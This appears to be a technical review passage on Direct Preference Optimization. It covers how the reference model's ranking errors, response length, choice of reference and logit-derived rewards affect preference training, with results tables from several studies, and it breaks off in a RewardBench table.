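If the reference misranks a pair by 50 nats, the pair's weight falls from its initial 0.5 to below 0.05 by the time the policy has corrected 30 nats of the error. Yuan and colleagues describe this as premature satisfaction, and it becomes more severe as the reference's error grows. Once the policy has corrected those 30 nats, the loss on the pair is also close to zero, so the training curve does not show that the ranking is still wrong.

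The same formula also makes correct initial rankings harder to reverse. If the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability 10 nats higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair can rise to 1.31 before the policy ranks the two incorrectly. Training therefore tends to preserve a pair's initial order, whether it is right or wrong.

IPO, a close relative of DPO, can be even more restrictive. Its loss targets a fixed increase of $1/(2\tau)$ in the margin over the reference, where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is 5 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference favours the rejected response by more than the target, a policy with zero IPO loss must rank the pair wrongly.

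Neither theorem depends on the kind of network or on how it learns. Theorem 4.1 shows how far training must move a model on a pair, but not whether a particular model will move that far or how it will rank pairs outside its training data.

### Why long responses produce large errors

Differences in length can easily produce errors of 50 or 100 nats, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. Suppose a model gives the tokens of both responses an average log-probability of −2. If the preferred response is 25 tokens longer, the error is 50 nats, and if it is 50 tokens longer, the error is 100 nats. Even with errors this large, the model may easily identify the longer response as the better one.

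The pairs that Chen and colleagues identify as hardest for Pythia-2.8B fit this account. In one pair from HH-RLHF, a user thanks the assistant for suggestions about VPN services. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected reply is a two-word acknowledgement. The reference model favours the rejected reply by 457.6 nats, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the policy ranked the pair correctly. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, up from 0.693 at the start, so DPO had moved the policy in the wrong direction.

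At the other extreme, the reported values are harder to explain. One preferred answer, about twice-baked potatoes, has an advantage of 675.9 nats over a rejected five-word question. That would require well over 100 nats per word, far more than a language model normally assigns. The printed example may be incomplete, or the calculation may contain an error. The theorem doesn't depend on these examples, but they are poor evidence about which pairs are easy.

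On the Stanford Human Preferences test set, which consists of Reddit comments, all the models ranked about 24 per cent of pairs correctly by whole-response probability. When Chen and colleagues corrected for length by using the average log-probability per token, the figures rose to between 41 and 45 per cent. Much of the poor ranking on this dataset therefore comes from differences in response length. However, DPO's loss uses whole-response probabilities, so errors caused by length are just as hard to correct as any others.

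### How real models rank preference pairs

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for fourteen models, seven of them base models, on up to 1,000 pairs from each of several datasets. Their models date from 2019 to early 2024. The table shows the results for six of them on two datasets, with length-corrected figures in brackets:

| Model | HH-RLHF test set | Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise |
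|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (base) | 46.0% (49.9%) | 65.9% (81.5%) |
| Pythia-2.8B (base) | 46.4% (51.0%) | 69.5% (90.3%) |
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 46.3% (52.1%) | 77.9% (93.6%) |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 45.8% (52.9%) | 77.4% (93.5%) |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 46.2% (49.5%) | 78.9% (94.3%) |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT and DPO | 46.5% (50.9%) | 79.6% (95.1%) |

Ranking accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent on the other datasets too, with the synthetic dataset the clear exception. The same model can therefore rank one dataset well and another no better than chance, so it makes little sense to call a base model a good or bad ranker in general.

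In the HH-RLHF column, the uncorrected ranking accuracies of all fourteen models range from 45.5 to 46.7 per cent. Sampling error with 1,000 pairs is about 1.6 points, so the test can't separate GPT-2 from Mistral-7B, a far more capable model. If DPO on this dataset helps some base models more than others, their overall ranking accuracy can't be the reason, because it is practically the same. The synthetic dataset does separate the models, so it would be a better test of whether initial ranking matters, but Chen and colleagues ran DPO only on HH-RLHF.

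The last three rows follow one base model through instruction tuning and DPO. Ranking changed very little on HH-RLHF. It also barely improved on UltraFeedback, even though Zephyr's DPO data came from that dataset. For UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues required a model to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing would achieve 4.2 per cent of the time. The base model succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, the SFT model 1.5 per cent and the DPO model 1.8 per cent.

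When Chen and colleagues used SFT to train several base models on preferred responses, ranking accuracy did not increase significantly. They don't find this surprising, since this training uses only the preferred responses and teaches the model nothing about how they compare with the rejected ones.

Later models also rank many pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, an SFT version, and one trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model. The stronger versions made fewer errors, but even the SimPO version ranked about 45 per cent of the pairs wrongly.

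### What DPO changes during training

To test whether DPO corrects initial ranking errors in practice, Chen and colleagues used it to train GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds per model. All three models had gone through SFT first, so the results are evidence about fine-tuned base models rather than purely pretrained ones. During DPO, the researchers tracked 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked each pair correctly.

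In the Pythia-2.8B run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily and the implicit reward margin grew for most pairs, including those the policy still ranked wrongly. When validation loss reached its lowest point, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. In all three models, the pairs the trained policy ranked correctly tended to be those the reference model had ranked correctly.

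These were training pairs, which should be the easiest to correct. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* reports a similar measurement on unseen pairs and different data. It applied DPO to Tulu 2 7B, an instruction-tuned descendant of Llama-2-7B, and tested the trained model on validation pairs from UltraFeedback. With $\beta=0.1$, reward accuracy reached 77.3 per cent, but ranking accuracy rose only from 43.9 to 46.2 per cent.

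The two figures describe the same pairs. For about three-quarters of them, DPO moved the policy's margin in the right direction relative to the reference. In most of the initially wrong cases, the move was too small to change which response was more probable. The net gain of 2.3 points equals about 4 per cent of the pairs Tulu 2 ranked wrongly before DPO. The learned reward worked on unseen pairs, even though the model's own ranking remained worse than chance.

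### Why the model's writing can still improve

Tulu 2's written answers also improved slightly. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's, rose from 8.50 to 9.38 per cent, though a gain this small could be noise. Mistral-7B after SFT improved more clearly in the same study. Its win rate rose from 7.57 to 14.03 per cent with $\beta=0.1$, although the trained policy still ranked only 49.5 per cent of the validation pairs correctly.

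The likely reason is that the ranking of two fixed responses has little direct effect on what a model writes. If a response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, the model's chance of producing it word for word is $e^{-400}$, so users will almost never see either response from the dataset. The answers they do see depend on how training on those pairs affects the probability of other text. A policy could reduce the margin by which it misranks a pair from 50 nats to 20 by making clear, detailed answers more probable in general. Its own answers would then be better even though it still ranked that pair wrongly.

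Higher ranking accuracy can also accompany worse writing. In the Tulu 2 experiment with $\beta$ lowered to 0.005, ranking accuracy reached 68.0 per cent, but the model's output became degenerate. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could learn to classify preference pairs very well without being able to write good text.

They explored this further by weakening or strengthening the reference. Their modified loss multiplies the reference margin by a factor $\gamma$:

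$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The factor $\gamma$ scales the reference term in the loss, so $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference. A pair is ranked correctly once its loss falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$, where $c$ is the size of the reference model's ranking error in nats. With $\beta=0.1$ and an error of 50 nats, halving $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.5 raises this threshold from 0.0067 to 0.079. At $\gamma=0$ the threshold is 0.693 for every pair. If ranking pairs correctly made answers better, weakening the reference should have improved both the rankings and the answers.

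Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2, then had GPT-4 compare 500 of each model's responses with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together at values of 1.25 and above, where the reference's influence is strongest. Across all the runs, the two rose together only while the model's weights stayed close to those of the reference. When the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, as had also happened during ordinary DPO training. The researchers suggest that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model gained in pre-training.

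This suggests that ranking accuracy can track progress early in training, but the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset. It also concerns how ranking changes during DPO rather than the effect of the starting ranking. None of these experiments varied a model's initial ranking while holding its other abilities fixed, so a good initial ranking could still make DPO more effective without being necessary.

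### Whether to concentrate on wrongly ranked pairs

HyPO, a modified version of DPO by Yuan and colleagues, replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative, which happens when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly. If $\beta=0.1$, the reference favours the rejected response by 50 nats and the policy now favours it by 20, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.05. HyPO gives it 0.88, so training keeps pushing the policy strongly towards the correct ranking. Averaged over Mistral and Llama 3 models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, HyPO's scores were 41.2 per cent higher than DPO's in relative terms. This suggests that DPO performs worse because it gives these pairs too little weight, although HyPO also changes the balance of weights across the whole training set.

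*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its method gives less weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly. Compared with DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2 to 54.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 20.6 to 22.5 per cent for Mistral-7B after SFT. A version that gave more weight to wrongly ordered pairs did worse than DPO.

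HyPO and FocalPO seem to conflict mostly because "wrong" has two meanings. HyPO acts on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly by probability. FocalPO acts on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly, meaning the policy has moved in the wrong direction since training began. In the example above, the policy has improved by 30 nats, so FocalPO leaves the weight almost unchanged. The two methods conflict only on pairs that the reference ranked wrongly and on which the policy has since become worse.

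Liu and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier finding they build on. They write that DPO often fails to correct rankings that the implicit reward had wrong before training, but at that stage the implicit reward is zero for every response, so it can't rank them. Chen and colleagues had measured the model's probabilities instead. The comparison between emphasising correct and incorrect pairs is also uneven. The exponent that controls the emphasis was 0.05 for correct pairs and 1 for incorrect ones, so the poor result for incorrect pairs may partly reflect the much stronger setting.

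### Why the same pair can help one model and harm another

A pair's usefulness to a model depends on more than whether the model already ranks it correctly. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that usefulness depends on the model as much as on the data, so a pair that improves one model may harm another. They estimate a pair's usefulness from gradients. If the update from a training pair points in the same direction as the average update from a set of validation pairs, training on that pair should improve the model's performance on the validation pairs.

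The estimate multiplies the gradient weights of the training and validation pairs by how closely their gradient directions agree. The weights are all equal when DPO begins, so only the directions distinguish one pair from another, and the model's initial ranking plays no part in the estimate. Two models that misrank the same pairs could therefore benefit from training on different pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate on Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, both after SFT. They trained the models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, divided those pairs into three equal groups by estimated usefulness, and continued training on each group separately. Training on the lowest group raised the loss on test pairs and made the average reward margin negative. The highest group helped at first but then caused overfitting. The middle group gave the steadiest improvement. The test set had only 300 pairs,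 and this part of the study measured loss and reward margin rather than the quality of written answers.

The exact calculation took almost ten hours for Llama-3.2-1B, so the researchers developed a substitute that took about five minutes. It combines the model's current implicit reward margin with the difference between the model's loss and the loss of a second model trained on the validation data. Across several model families, training on the 50 to 64 per cent of pairs selected this way improved win rates by an average of 13.58 per cent over training on all the pairs.

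*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) links a preference pair's usefulness to the model's capacity. It ranks pairs by their DPO loss in models that have not trained on them, drops the hardest, and trains on the rest from easy to hard. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64 per cent for a 3B model to 81 per cent for a 14B model, so the larger model could apparently learn from pairs that did not help the smaller one. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also selects pairs by a model-based measure of difficulty, the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Its selected subsets matched or outperformed the full datasets, both for DPO and for training explicit reward models.

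A pair's difficulty can also be independent of the model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define it by the gap between the ratings that the pair's two responses received when the dataset was built. They trained Llama-3-8B, after SFT, on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different rating gaps. Results on AlpacaEval 2 became steadily worse as the gap narrowed. They attribute the harm partly to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones.

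The preferred responses in those close pairs were still reasonable examples to imitate, even though comparing them with the rejected responses caused problems. Pang and colleagues got better results by running DPO on the clearer pairs and then SFT on the preferred responses from the 7,387 closest pairs.

Theorem 3.1 gives one reason to expect little from such comparisons. If raters split 55 to 45, the ideal policy with $\beta=0.1$ shifts the log-probability margin between the two responses by only 2 nats from the reference, whichever model DPO starts from. A dataset with one label per pair records that split as a clear preference, so DPO keeps training toward a larger margin than the raters' opinions justify.

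## Changing the reference model without changing the starting model

DPO usually uses the starting model as the reference too, so if a poor starting model makes DPO work badly, the cause could be its weights or its role as the reference. Several groups have separated these effects by keeping the same starting model and changing or removing the reference. Their starting models were all instruction-tuned, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

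### How a separate reference changes training

With a separate reference, the pair weights differ before the first update instead of all starting at 0.5. Suppose the policy's margin is −5 nats on two pairs, and the reference's margin is 5 on one and −15 on the other. With $\beta=1$, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the second pair has almost no effect on training. With $\beta=0.01$, they are 0.525 and 0.475, and the choice of reference hardly matters.

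The value of $\beta$ also changes the policy's target. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one response, the policy's ideal margin is the reference's margin plus 1.4 nats at $\beta=1$, or plus 139 nats at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=1$, DPO therefore trains the policy to nearly match the reference's margins. This achieves little when the reference is a copy of the starting model, but it could help a lot when the reference is better than the starting model. A good separate reference should therefore work best with a larger $\beta$ than usual.

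### Loosening the constraint

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* first kept the usual reference and varied only its strength. The experiments trained Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, and Tulu 2 7B, on UltraFeedback pairs:

| β | Mistral-7B after SFT: length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2 7B: same measure |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
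| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | Degenerate output |

The best values were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used. The test has about 800 instructions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly one point, and some differences between neighbouring rows may be noise. The fall at the bottom of the table is too large to be noise. A much smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B after SFT, showed the same pattern with smaller gains, rising from 4.82 per cent to a peak of 5.89 per cent.

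The researchers traced the instability to individual tokens. At low $\beta$, DPO enormously changed the probabilities of a small group of tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, so answers grew longer. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes to a few tokens within them.

### Removing the reference

The same study then dropped the reference model from the loss, which is the $\gamma=0$ case of Chen and colleagues' scaled objective. Mistral's best score without it was 12.84 per cent, above the score with no preference training but below DPO's 16.25. Its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 after DPO and 205 before preference training. The model trained without a reference ranked 69.7 per cent of validation pairs correctly, compared with 60.5 per cent for the DPO model, so better ranking again accompanied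 a lower score.

A third version used the SFT model as the reference but left out the prompt, so it measured only the response's probability as free-standing text. This version reached 13.63 per cent, with answers of 389 tokens. A reference without access to the prompt can therefore prevent most of the lengthening, though it doesn't match ordinary DPO.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference and put something else in its place. Their method, also called SimPO, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. Write $a_\theta(y)$ for that average and $m$ for a fixed target margin. The loss on one pair is

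$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)]-m\big).$$

Averaging removes the large errors that length differences cause in DPO, because two responses with the same average score equally, whatever their lengths. With the target $m$, training then aims for the preferred response to have a clearly higher average than the other.

Meng and colleagues compared the methods from four starting models, with separately tuned settings for each. They trained the two SFT models on UltraFeedback's ready-made pairs and the two Instruct models on pairs of their own responses:

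| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SimPO without length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | Not reported |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | Not reported |

These are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO won in every row, but the last column shows that dropping the reference model did not cause the improvement. Without its length correction, SimPO scored below DPO and produced long, repetitive text, much as in the Mistral experiment above. Setting the target margin to zero lowered scores less, to 16.8 and 30.9 per cent for the two Mistral models, both still above DPO.

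More recent runs support the result, but only when win rates are adjusted for length. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) compared SimPO and DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. SimPO had the higher length-adjusted win rate, by 44.0 to 41.8 per cent on Llama and 73.1 to 66.9 on Gemma. DPO had the higher raw win rate, by 39.5 to 37.7 on Llama and 70.4 to 66.1 on Gemma, with answers about 8 per cent longer.

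Sun's method keeps the reference model and also uses it to generate text. Whenever the policy still ranks a pair wrongly, the loss also penalises the answer the reference generates by choosing the most probable token at each step. This raised DPO's length-adjusted scores to 46.4 and 78.2 per cent. Since the reference is a copy of the starting model, the penalty moves the policy away from the starting model's tendencies, even those that appear in neither response in the pair.

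Meng and colleagues found that policies trained with SimPO stayed fairly close to the starting model even without a reference model. They attribute this to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. They saw no collapse with well-tuned settings, but they warn that without a reference, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates.

### Borrowing a stronger reference

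If a weak reference holds the policy back, a stronger one ought to help. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* tested this with two outside models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose own length-adjusted win rates were 20.55 and 34.40 per cent. The table gives the best score for each combination over the values of $\beta$ tried:

| Starting model | Reference: own copy | Reference: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Reference: Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
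|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 16.25% | 20.25% | 15.37% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.46% | 7.85% | 11.17% |

Llama 3 was by far the stronger reference, but using it did not improve Mistral. Tulu did worse with the Mistral reference than before any DPO, and its output degenerated at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or below. The researchers conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, probably through a similar architecture or similar pre-training data. Compatibility doesn't require a shared token vocabulary, since Tulu and Llama 3 were compatible even though they split text differently.

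The evidence for this condition is thin. Tulu's gain from the Llama reference is 0.7 points, which could easily be noise. The study also measures compatibility only by the scores that compatibility is supposed to explain, and the researchers ask for better tools. Mistral's gain of 4 points is more convincing. It came at $\beta=1$, a hundred times the best value when the reference was a copy of Mistral itself, as one would expect if DPO was copying margins from a better model. The trained policy almost matched its reference but did not surpass it.

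Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, conclude instead that the choice of reference matters little. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against seven instruction-tuned references, ranging from the model itself to one with 14 billion parameters. Six of the seven references, each used alone, beat almost every mixture they tried. They suggest treating the reference as a check on grammatical coherence, with the preference pairs providing nearly all the useful signal.

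Wu and Echarghaoui's set-up would make most references look alike, though. They trained for one pass over 5,000 pairs and measured length-corrected ranking accuracy, not the quality of the model's answers. They also used a version of DPO that divides log-ratios by length. This shrinks differences between references from tens of nats to something like a fraction of a nat, so all seven references give the pairs similar weights unless $\beta$ is much larger than usual. Their result may hold for that version of DPO without contradicting the gain for Mistral.

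### Training a better reference from the same model

Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, avoids the question of compatibility. It first trains the starting model with DPO or SimPO and keeps the result as a "guiding" reference. It then returns to the starting weights and runs DPO on the same pairs with that reference. Pairs that the model learned well in the first run get high weights, and pairs it failed to learn get low ones.

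| Starting model | Before | DPO, own copy as reference | DPO, DPO-trained guide | DPO, SimPO-trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B after SFT | 6.1% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.0% | 36.3% | 39.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 18.6% | 24.8% | 27.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2% | 52.2% | 53.3% | 54.6% |

Making the guide doubles the amount of training, so Pan and colleagues also gave ordinary DPO two passes through the data. Ordinary DPO then reached 11.0 per cent from the Llama SFT model and 35.2 per cent from the Instruct version, against 12.5 and 39.3 per cent for Pre-DPO. This is the best-controlled comparison of references available, because the starting weights, the preference pairs and the amount of training all match. Changing the reference had a real but modest effect. In the earlier study of Mistral, nearly the same method raised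 the result by only half a point, from 16.24 to 16.75 per cent.

SimPO-trained guides had much larger effects on the SFT models. For Qwen, using one as the reference raised DPO's result by 12.4 points, with the same starting weights and the same pairs. The guide already had most of that improvement, scoring 34.7 per cent itself, and this comparison does not control for the extra training. Even so, it shows that much of the improvement from another method can be transferred through the reference. The best $\beta$ rose too, from 0.005 to 0.2.

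The guide may have helped the SFT models mainly by correcting for length. In the UltraFeedback pairs used for these models, the length difference between the two responses averaged 47 per cent of the longer one, compared with 22 to 30 per cent in the pairs for the Instruct models. With the Llama Instruct model, the SimPO-trained guide did slightly worse than an ordinary copy of the starting model.

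Pan and colleagues also tested whether a guide has to be trained on the pairs it weights. They split UltraFeedback in half and trained Qwen2.5-3B, after SFT, on each half. On one half, DPO scored 11.6 per cent with a copy of the starting model as the reference, 12.9 with a guide trained on the other half, and 13.9 with a guide trained on the same half. On the other half, the three scores were between 13.8 and 14.1. A guide seems to work better on pairs it was trained on, but the benefit is unreliable.

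### Updating and merging references

The reference can also change during training. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. TR-DPO gradually moves the reference towards the policy or periodically replaces it, while sDPO trains on the data in stages and uses the policy from one stage as the reference for the next. Pan and colleagues point out the drawback that the more often the reference is updated to match the policy, the closer the pair weights return to being equal.

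Updating can also build errors into the reference. Fu and Xue ran three rounds of DPO on Llama3.2-3B after SFT, with fresh responses and some deliberately reversed labels in each round. When the latest policy became the next reference, results peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They tried averaging the weights of the policies from all rounds so far, in proportions learned from the preference data.

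With no penalty for relying on one policy, the learned average put almost all its weight on a single policy, and the final model beat the SFT model in 63.0 per cent of comparisons. With a moderate penalty, which spread the weight over policies from several rounds, it won 68.4 per cent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because changing the reference in one round also changes the policy that starts the next round, and therefore the responses used in the next set of pairs.

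### What a better reference can and cannot repair

A better reference can fix faults in how DPO weights its pairs. It can stop length differences from distorting the weights and give the policy a better target than its own starting margins. These faults are large in practice. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that the rewards implied an average correction of only 0.20 nats per pair, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69. But a better reference only partly fixes the problem, since Yuan and colleagues found many wrongly ranked pairs even with a SimPO-trained reference.

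Because a reference acts only through the pair weights, it can't change which answers the starting model makes likely, or how an update on one response spreads to others. The experiments with borrowed references show that the starting model matters even when the reference is the same. Mistral and Tulu began within a point of each other and trained on the same pairs. They finished 12.4 points apart when both used the Mistral reference, and 4.2 points apart when both used the Llama reference. Something in the starting weights must explain these gaps, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify it.

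SimPO's results support the same conclusion. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, DPO improved the Instruct models by about 2 to 3 points more than it improved the SFT models. If weaker references had caused this difference, it should have disappeared with SimPO, which uses no reference model, but it was still about 2 to 3 points. The Instruct models' advantage probably came from their weights or from training on their own responses.

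No experiment has yet settled how much of the harm from a weak starting model comes from its use as the starting point and how much from its use as the reference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* came close, by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data and then running DPO on clean pairs. DPO's win rate fell further as that percentage rose, but the worsened model was both the starting model and the reference. Training the worsened model with the original Llama as the reference, and the original Llama with the worsened model as the reference, would show which role caused the drop.

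## What reward information a model holds before DPO

A model's starting weights affect how much DPO helps, even when the reference model stays the same. One possible explanation is the information the weights already contain about which responses are better. This information might appear in the model's next-token probabilities or in its answers when prompted to judge responses. Researchers have measured both, and the evidence suggests that they matter mainly when the model labels its own training pairs.

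### How next-token training yields a reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every language model trained to predict text already contains a reward function, which anyone can compute without further training. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and each token is one of their choices.

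Write $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for a possible next token, and $s'$ for the text once that token is added. The network gives each token a score $f(s,a)$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{f(s,b)}}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=f(s,a)-V(s),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{f(s,b)}.$$

Reinforcement learning has formulas of the same shape. Imagine an agent that seeks reward but also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Its soft Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the total it can expect if it chooses $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. With the bonus at a standard strength, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. *IQ-Learn* (2021) introduced the method that Li and colleagues use to infer these values from recorded behaviour. It looks for the $Q$ that maximises the sum,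 over all the expert's choices, of

$$Q(s,a)-\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

If we replace the Q-values with logits, this expression becomes $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the quantity that next-token training maximises. The logits of a fully trained model are therefore a valid solution for $Q$.

The Bellman equation then connects $Q$ to the reward. The value of a choice is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, so $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$. Solving for the reward and using the logits as $Q$ gives

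$$r(s,a)=f(s,a)-V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

When these rewards are added up over a whole response, every $V$ cancels except the first, provided the value after the last token is set to zero:

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x).$$

### What this reward measures

The remaining $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two responses. The recovered reward therefore ranks responses in the same order as the model's probabilities, and its accuracy equals the model's ranking accuracy. On HH-RLHF, this reward would be slightly less accurate than chance for every model that Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested.

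The theory therefore gives no reward information about whole responses beyond what is in the model's probabilities. The model's internal activations may still contain more. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers can recover reward signals from the representations of OLMo, Llama and Mistral models, but these classifiers need training first.

The recovered reward measures agreement with the training text. Li and colleagues note that a response gets a higher reward if it occurs often in the data. If a popular misconception appears ten times as often as its correction, a model that matches the text perfectly gives the misconception a reward 2.3 nats higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reward its own false or harmful outputs if they fit its learned patterns. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, call this "mimetic bias": the reward measures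 how likely a chain of reasoning is, not whether it is sound.

Li and colleagues prove that preferences based on the recovered reward stay close to the true ones, but the proof assumes that the people who wrote the training text were pursuing the true reward. That assumption is reasonable in robotics. With ten expert demonstrations of a simulated hopping robot, *IQ-Learn* recovered rewards that correlated at 0.99 with the real ones. But web authors write to inform, sell, joke and insult, and few are trying to produce what a rater would want from an assistant.

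The guarantee is also weak for long responses. If the model's log-probability for any token is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another is off by at most $T\varepsilon/2$ for responses of $T$ tokens. At 200 tokens, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, or about a 1 per cent error in each token's probability, makes this bound 1. The bound is then uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

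SFT should bring the reward closer to what raters want, because the "experts" are then whoever wrote the good example responses. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes a similar argument about SFT. But in experiments by Chen, Malladi and colleagues, SFT barely changed ranking accuracy.

### Accuracy on a preference benchmark

Li and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs for evaluating reward models. They compared it with explicit reward models and with prompted judges, which answer a question about response quality. The table shows the best of each, with accuracy in per cent:

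| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from logits | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Prompted judge | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Explicit reward model (Skywork, 8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

The reward from logits tied with the best explicit reward model overall, but only because of its large lead in chat. In maths and code, it did little better than chance.

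These figures are weak evidence about base models because the logits came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Developers usually give released Instruct models some preference training as well, which the theory doesn't cover. The reward also differed from the one in the derivation. Li and colleagues gave each token 0.93 times the weight of the one before, with a minimum weight of 0.03 from the 50th token on. The score therefore depends mostly on how a response begins, and length affects it much less than it affects plain log-probability.

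Unequal weights cause another problem. Adding the same number to every logit at one position changes $V$ there but none of the probabilities, so next-token training does not determine $V$. The $V$ terms cancel in the plain sum but not when the weights are unequal, so the weighted score depends partly on a quantity that training left arbitrary.

In their experiment with a base model, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in maths, to maximise a reward computed from its own frozen logits. Its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. In their example, the untrained model drifted into printing Python code, while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. The training probably worked by making the model's most typical answers more frequent, since the reward is based on its own log-probabilities.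 Li and colleagues also show that a second round would in theory add nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward computed from its own logits.

### Asking the model for a verdict

A model may also be able to judge responses when asked. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, tested this on both base and instruction-tuned models. Here IPO stands for "implicit preference optimization" and is unrelated to the DPO variant also called IPO. They show the model a prompt and one response, ask whether the response is good, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. In one example, a correct Fibonacci function gets a "Yes" probability of 0.67 and a faulty one gets 0.35. The model judges a pair correctly if the preferred response gets the higher "Yes" probability.

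They ran the test on RewardBench, whose 23 sets of pairs they group into four categories. Each cell below gives the average accuracy of the base model, followed by that of its instruction-tuned version:

| Model | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7 → 64.4 | 50.5 → 52.8 | 23.5 → 88.1 | 59.5 → 80.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 → 62.1 | 61.6 → 67.2 | 98.2 → 98.2 | 52.2 → 80.2 |
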